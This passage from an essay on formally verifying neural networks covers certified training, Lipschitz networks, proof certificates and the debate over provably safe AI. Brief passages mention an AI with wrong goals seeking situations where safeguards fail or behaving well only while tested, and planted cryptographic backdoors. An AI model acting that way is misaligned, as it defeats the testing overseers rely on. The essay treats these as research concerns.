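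Yuhao Mao, Yani Zhang and Vechev proved in 2024 that even the best relaxation of any fixed number of ReLUs and layers at once is inexact on some networks. They also found that adding polynomially many well-chosen ReLUs to a network can make such relaxations exact, which is impossible if each ReLU is relaxed separately. Verification can still be slow, because finding the exact convex set for a layer can be NP-hard. For the 3-SAT network, this set would directly give the maximum of g.

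### Certified training

Certified training builds a relaxation into the training process, so that the finished network is easier to verify with that relaxation. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which is high when the correct class has a low score. For robustness, the loss should be the highest one that any image within the allowed distance produces, but finding that image is as hard as verification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes two substitutes. Adversarial training attacks the network and uses the highest loss it finds, which may be too low. Interval training uses interval bounds to calculate a loss that is never too low but may be far too high.

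Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 1 on the worst image an attack finds, while interval bounds guarantee only that it trails by at most 4. With the usual loss, ln(1 + e^(−lead)), the losses are 0.31 and 4.02, and the true worst-case loss lies between them. Recent methods combine the two losses. For example, MTL-IBP takes their weighted average, which is 0.68 if the interval loss has a weight of 0.1.

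Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, yet networks trained with them have done better than networks trained with tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter bounds can jump as the weights change, which makes the loss harder to minimize.

Mixed losses produce more accurate networks, but they take more work to verify. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares verification methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos in ten classes, when each color value can change by up to 2/255 of its range. After pure interval training, interval bounds alone proved 54.2% of test images robust, and a complete verifier raised this only to 56.0%. After training with STAPS, a mixed method, interval bounds proved 0.7%, while the complete verifier proved 64.2%.

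These searches take a lot of computing time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that verifying one group of MTL-IBP networks took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and led to the same ranking of the best networks. The paper recommends aiming for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising the time limits.

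### What certified training costs in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Standard accuracy is the share of the original images that the network classifies correctly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares certified and adversarial training on networks with the same architecture. The table also includes the networks used in the 2026 competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

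| CIFAR-10 network | Radius | Standard accuracy | Withstood attacks | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (De Palma) | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Certified training (De Palma) | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Certified training (competition) | 2/255 | 83.54% | – | 66.04% |
| Adversarial training (De Palma) | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Certified training (De Palma) | 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
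| Certified training (competition) | 8/255 | 57.19% | – | 35.49% |

De Palma's certified figures cover the first 500 test images. The adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 73.3% of images, but the verifier could not prove robustness for most of those within ten minutes per image. The 1.2% certified figure therefore does not mean that the network is fragile.

De Palma also trained the certified networks to imitate the internal features of the adversarially trained ones. At 2/255, this raised average standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, it raised standard accuracy by about a point but made no clear difference to certified accuracy.

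The gap is much wider against the best uncertified networks. In 2020 a vision transformer that was not required to be robust classified 99.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that withstood attacks on about 74% of images at 8/255, twice the certified accuracy of the competition network. Their network was far larger and used extra training images, so not all of the difference is due to certification.

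Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. Kaulen and colleagues retuned plain interval training, a method from 2018, and reached 35.35% certified accuracy. This is almost the same as the competition network, although standard accuracy was lower, at 50.98%. They also found that published results are probably too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings using the test images, and choosing them on separate images gave worse results.

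### Networks with a built-in limit on change

Another approach is to limit how fast the network's output can change. With a bound on the Lipschitz constant, a single run of the network is enough to calculate a guaranteed distance from the top score's lead M, like the earlier M/L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives this distance as M/(√2·L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of class scores, measured in Euclidean distance. The √2 is there because the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the whole list. With L = 1 and top scores of 2.1 and 0.7, M is 1.4 and the guaranteed distance is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99.

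Computing L exactly is NP-hard for an ordinary network, but an upper bound is easy to compute. An affine map's constant is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on L. For ordinary networks this bound is usually far too large. For example, ten layers that each have a constant of 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if no vector is stretched by all ten. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore restrict every layer to a constant of 1 and train the network to produce large leads within that limit.

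One such network in *LipNeXt* (2026) has 68 million parameters and was trained with extra computer-generated images. On CIFAR-10, its standard accuracy is 85.4% and its certified accuracy is 53.3% at a Euclidean distance of 108/255. Changing all 3,072 color values of an image by 2/255 moves it a distance of 111/255, so the network's guarantees cover nearly every change allowed at the smaller radius in the table. They also cover many other changes, such as a large change to a single pixel, which partly explains why the certified accuracy is below 66%.

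Lipschitz networks can also measure distance by the largest coordinate difference. Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, a network of this kind, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at a radius of 8/255, higher than that of any ReLU network in their comparison. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

### Families with fast verifiers

Some restricted families of networks are easy to verify for certain properties and hard for others. A two-level lattice network takes the minimum of each group of affine functions and outputs the largest of these minimums. Its output exceeds a threshold exactly when every function in at least one group does. A verifier can check this with one linear program per group, so it can find the network's exact maximum in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

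Finding the minimum is hard. For each clause of a 3-SAT formula, we make a group from the functions 1 − l₁, 1 − l₂ and 1 − l₃. If the output is below ½ at some point in the box, every clause has a literal above ½, and rounding the inputs gives a satisfying assignment. Conversely, a satisfying assignment gives an output of 0. Proving that the output is always at least ½ is therefore coNP-hard. The polynomial-time algorithm in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* handles both directions, but only for a fixed number of inputs.

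In input-convex networks, which Brandon Amos, Lei Xu and Zico Kolter introduced in 2017, all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Linear programming can find the minimum output, but finding the maximum is NP-hard because the cut network is one of these networks.

Sometimes a classifier only needs protection against changes of label in one direction. Someone who writes a malicious program wants a detector to label it harmless, but nobody gains from making a harmless program look malicious. Samuel Pfrommer and colleagues used convex networks for such cases in 2023. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so one gradient calculation gives a guarantee. Suppose a positive score means "malicious", a program scores 3, and the absolute values of the score's slopes in all coordinates add up to 20 at that point. The label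 then can't change unless some coordinate moves by at least 3/20, or 0.15. The drawback is that the inputs labeled harmless must form a convex set.

Designers can also enforce some properties directly. To guarantee that an output y never exceeds τ, they can replace it with

τ − ReLU(τ − y)

Interval bounds prove this property immediately, and the addition does not change the network's function if the original network already satisfied the property. A similar addition could make a collision-avoidance network follow a fixed rule about its advisories. Local robustness is harder to enforce this way, because we don't know the correct label for each new image in advance.

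### Delivering a network with a proof

A verifier may spend hours finding a proof that takes seconds to check. If it records the proof, the recipient of the network can check the proof instead of trusting the verifier.

The earlier proof that y is at most 1 for the |x₁ − x₂| network has two cases. When y equals x₁ − x₂, adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1, so the certificate only has to list the case and the multipliers, 1 and 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist in general: if a list of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them with nonnegative multipliers gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. A checker only multiplies and adds, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

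Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added certificates of this kind to the verifier Marabou in 2022. On ACAS Xu, Marabou produced a valid proof in almost all cases, with little extra computing time. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer instead record the tree of ReLU cases from a branch-and-bound search, and their checker confirms each case itself, so different verifiers can share one proof format.

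A tree of cases can be exponentially large even if the property has a short proof. One example is the property that b(x₁) + … + b(x_n) is at most −0.4 when n is odd and the inputs, each between 0 and 1, add up to n/2. This is true because n/2 is ½ away from the nearest whole number, so the inputs' distances to the nearer of 0 and 1 must add up to at least ½.

A verifier that splits some ReLUs and relaxes the others separately cannot use this argument. Each split only determines whether one input is above or below ½. Until more than half of the inputs are known to be on the same side, the verifier can't rule out that every input is 0 or 1 except for some unsplit ones, whose penalties the relaxation ignores. Every branch therefore needs at least (n + 1)/2 splits. For n = 101, the tree has at least 2^51 cases, or about 2 × 10^15. Robert Jeroslow used essentially the same example in 1974 to show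 that branch and bound can fail on trivial integer programs.

A richer proof format could include the short argument, but unless NP equals coNP, every format leaves some safe networks without a short certificate. Designers can avoid those networks by building ones with accurate interval bounds or a known Lipschitz constant, because many properties of such networks have short proofs.

### Explanations weaker than proofs

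In *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center proposed that a weaker kind of certificate might always exist when a circuit has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which map each string of 3n bits to a string of the same length, with no two inputs sharing an output. The property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

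For n = 20, 2^40 inputs end in 20 zeros, and a random output has a one in 2^20 chance of ending in 20 zeros too. A random circuit would therefore have about a million violations. A circuit with none almost certainly has some structure that explains why.

Neyman conjectured that a short string can always identify such structure. Under this conjecture, a polynomial-time checker accepts some short string for every circuit with the property, but accepts no string for 99% of random circuits. The string need not be a proof, because the checker may also accept strings for a few circuits that lack the property.

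Neyman published the conjecture as an open problem. If NP equals coNP, every circuit with the property has a short ordinary proof, and the conjecture is true. Refuting it would therefore settle a much older problem, by showing that NP and coNP differ and so that P and NP differ too.

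## What does worst-case hardness imply for guarantees about AI systems?

Unless P equals NP, no verifier is both exact and fast on every network. Some researchers want developers to prove that powerful AI systems are safe before anyone uses them, and others cite the hardness of verification as evidence that such proofs are impossible. The theorems do not rule out proofs about particular systems, especially ones designed to be proved safe. They also do not address the separate difficulty of stating mathematically what "safe" means.

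### The proposals

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that mathematical proof is the only guaranteed way to control an AI more intelligent than people, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In the paper's plan, AI discovers useful algorithms and writes them as code, together with a proof that the code meets a specification chosen by people. Computers, drones and DNA synthesizers check the proof and run only code that has one. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the verified programs "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy, so they do not plan to verify today's large networks directly.

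*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9. Clark Barrett co-wrote both this paper and the Reluplex paper that stated the NP-completeness result, so the group knew of that result.

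### Who argues from hardness?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the approach, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library for testing programs. The talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes three objections:

- Even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verifiers. Proofs that treat its floating-point numbers as real numbers are also irrelevant to the program that runs.
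- Proving safety relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches the world.
- Hand-written or AI-written software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so the risks of networks will remain.

None of these depends on NP-hardness. The first is about the size of today's models and what today's verification tools can handle. Dickson objected that advocates expect proofs to guarantee failure rates of effectively 0% in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can be a limit on the probability of harm, so the approach does not require a 0% failure rate.

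Most papers that appeal to complexity theory reject guarantees in principle. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, cites Katz and colleagues to argue that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and fast. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete and counts this as one of five independent proofs that alignment is impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses undecidability and PSPACE-hardness to argue that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI.

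### From "NP-hard" to "impossible"

Agarwal's first theorem is largely the familiar result that a sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks cannot always be fast if P and NP differ. Agarwal states it for every non-trivial property, which is too broad. For example, "the output is positive when every input is 0" is non-trivial because it holds for some networks and not others, but running the network once decides it.

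The second theorem makes the stronger claim that a sound and fast verifier must fail to prove some true properties even if P equals NP. The argument is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and a safe network can agree with an unsafe one on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with classifiers that output 1 when x is greater than a constant θ and count as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so tests on other inputs give the same results for both.

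But verifiers for MLPs read the network's parameters θ, and one bound calculation covers infinitely many inputs. The theorem therefore limits testers who can only run a network, such as outside users of a model whose weights are secret.

Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs, then tried to prove that its output is at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval bounds proved this for only 49% of the square, and Agarwal presents this result as confirmation of the theorems. However, the 32 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each, so an exact verifier could settle the question with at most 529 linear programs.

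Yao tries to extend the hardness result to safety standards that tolerate some failures. But the theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest non-zero error rate the system could have, which allow no failures at all. For a network with 100 input bits, that smallest rate is one in 2^100. Yao suggests that society will demand at most one failure per billion operations from high-impact systems. About three billion random tests without a failure would support that standard with 95% confidence, if the inputs in use have the same distribution as the test inputs.

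Yao replies to this kind of evidence that a capable AI with the wrong goals might search for rare situations in which safeguards fail, or behave well only while people are testing it. This is a good reason to want proofs that cover every input, since random tests are less informative when an adversary is searching for bad inputs. But the search doesn't make a given network any harder to verify, because verification already considers the worst input, and NP-hardness is a result about the worst network.

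Worst-case hardness is a bigger problem when an adversary supplies the network, because they can choose one that is hard to verify, for example by planting a cryptographic backdoor. The recipient's best defense may be to refuse any network that comes without a proof.

### The comparison with ordinary software

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* concerns procedures that must work for every system, but developers do not need such a procedure. The same distinction applies to ordinary software. Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to every non-trivial property of the function a program computes, so verifying arbitrary programs is harder than verifying MLPs.

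Engineers have nevertheless verified particular programs. Tegmark and Omohundro's main example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years.

This was possible because the programmers designed the code for verification and knew why it should work. For example, a programmer may know that a loop stops because a counter goes down by one each time. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer can write this reason next to the loop, and the verifier only has to check it.

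Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are good, without recording why they are good. The success of seL4 therefore supports designing AI systems to be verifiable more than it supports verifying existing networks afterward.

### Does training produce hard networks?

Yao's argument assumes that an AI architecture can fit any pattern of yes/no answers on a given number of inputs. This shows that the architecture can represent networks that are hard to verify, but not that training produces them. An architecture large enough to represent the 3-SAT network g can also represent the network whose weights are all 0, which is trivial to verify. Wurm similarly notes that backdoor detection may have easy instances despite its worst-case complexity.

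The difficulty of verifying trained networks is partly an empirical question. The best verifiers solved most of the problems in the 2026 competition, although many of those problems covered small input sets. No known theorem shows that training avoids hard networks in general, and the results on random noise do not settle the question either.

A capable model might also become hard to verify because of what it has learned to do. Suppose a language model can reliably multiply any two 300-digit numbers in its prompt. Proving that it never outputs a particular 600-digit number means proving that this number is not the product of two 300-digit numbers. If it is, a fast verifier for such properties could find the two factors by repeatedly narrowing the range allowed for the first number in the prompt. Nobody has published a fast way to factor numbers of this size on ordinary computers.

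The hardness in this example comes from the model's actual abilities, so it remains even though most weight settings never occur in training. But it also depends on choosing an unusual property to verify. Proving that the same model never sends a message to an unauthorized address might not require any reasoning about multiplication, particularly if a separate program controls the addresses.

### Can AI find the proofs?

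Tegmark and Omohundro describe verification as a search through possible proofs. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy. A checker for the proof language Metamath needs only 300 lines of Python. In 2023 they predicted that machine learning would soon transform theorem proving, and it has. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a Lean version of each proof.

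Better AI can therefore remove much of the labor that made seL4 so expensive, but it can't shorten a proof that has to be long. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which every statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. They conclude that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is correct for a finite computer, because checking every case would either prove the property or find a violation. But a property can be true even if nobody could ever write down a proof of it. For a network with 300 input bits, a proof that checks every case has to cover about 2 × 10^90 of them, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

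If NP and coNP differ, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, so even a more intelligent prover could not find one. An AI that designs the system along with the proof could avoid such networks. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting a proof into two separate parts of length n reduces the search from 2^(2n) candidates to 2^n + 2^n. For n = 50, that is a reduction from about 1.3 × 10^30 to 2.3 × 10^15. Proofs about programs can often be split this way because programmers divide programs into functions with separate jobs, but trained networks may have no such divisions.

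Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that every fixed, sound verifier has a complexity threshold beyond which it cannot certify compliant behavior, and that more computing power would not remove this limit. The complexity of a behavior here is the length of the shortest program that produces its description. The limit cannot apply to linear properties of ReLU networks, because a verifier that tries every activation pattern will eventually prove any true property, however complex the network is. For richer policies, Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

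### Verifying something other than the network

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier to check an AI system's output instead of the system itself. In one of their examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, and the verifier proves that the two programs are equivalent. The proof is about the translation, so it holds regardless of how the model works. Similarly, if a network proposes satisfying assignments for 3-SAT formulas, a short program can check each proposal even if nobody can verify the network.

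This approach works well when a single output is easy to check. A self-driving car's next maneuver may be hard to check, because its safety depends on everything that other drivers might do. The checker must then consider every future in the world model, which can be as hard as verifying the network for every input. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold while the car is driving, and a backup system with a more limited specification for when they don't. The checker also guarantees only safety, not usefulness, since it could meet that guarantee by rejecting every maneuver.

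Tegmark and Omohundro would prefer to replace networks with verified code. They argue that the advantage of networks is in learning, and that ordinary code can run a good algorithm just as efficiently once training has found it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

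Addition has a short, exact algorithm, but recognizing a cat may not. Translating a network into code doesn't by itself make it easier to verify, since any MLP can be written as a short program with a long table of weights. The code must also have a structure that a proof can use. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might need human-level general intelligence to turn all its knowledge into such code, which could be too late for a plan meant to make that kind of AI safe.

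The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved its Safeguarded AI program toward verifying what AI produces. It had invited teams to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped the selection process and would broaden its mathematical tools from the control of physical systems to areas including software and hardware verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the tools should let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artifacts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI and names cybersecurity as the first main application.

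### Proofs from understanding a network

Researchers can also try to recover the missing reasons from a trained network. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behavior. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used it to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

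One proof is to run the model on every list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 lists, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof can use the model's mechanism, which gives larger numbers more attention and copies the number with the most. This proof can cover many lists at once by bounding how much the smaller numbers interfere.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the model works, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated through the proof. The guarantees were weaker than most properties verifiers check, because a lower bound on accuracy allows some wrong answers.

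Finding the mechanism can itself be hard. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small subset of a network's units that reproduces its behavior. Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard even if it only has to match the network on one input. The proof turns a graph into a network with these parts:

- a unit for each vertex, which is on for the chosen input
- a unit for each edge, which is on only if the units for both its ends are on
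- an output that is on only if at least three edge units are on

Suppose the graph has at least three edges, so the output is on, and a circuit may keep only six of the vertex and edge units. To keep the output on, the circuit needs three edge units and the vertex units for their endpoints. Only three vertex units fit within the limit, so the edges must form a triangle. Replacing the triangle with a clique of k vertices gives the general reduction.

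If a circuit has to match the network on every 0/1 input, even checking a proposed circuit is coNP-hard. But a proof can use any circuit that researchers understand well enough to calculate useful bounds, even if it isn't the smallest. The worst-case result doesn't show that such circuits are hard to find in trained models.

### No formula for harm

Even a polynomial-time verifier would need a formal property to verify, and nobody has written "causes no harm" as a formula over pixels or words. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Verifying instead that the chatbot never gives advice it believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. A measurable substitute for harm might match people's judgments in normal situations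 but diverge from them once a system optimizes for it.

Some systems have simpler specifications. Nobody can define a correct pedestrian detector over pixels, but "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to define in terms of positions and speeds. A proof of safety then depends on a world model that connects images to positions. Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to account for errors in this model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37%.

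Biology is much harder to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers to require a proof that their products are safe. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not know what all human DNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models by pointing out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model makes those assumptions explicit, so other people can examine them.

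Computer security is a more promising place to start. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, and better verifiers could make such guarantees much easier to obtain. But better verifiers would not settle how to specify that an AI will not exploit human psychology, a question that a commenter raised about *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.
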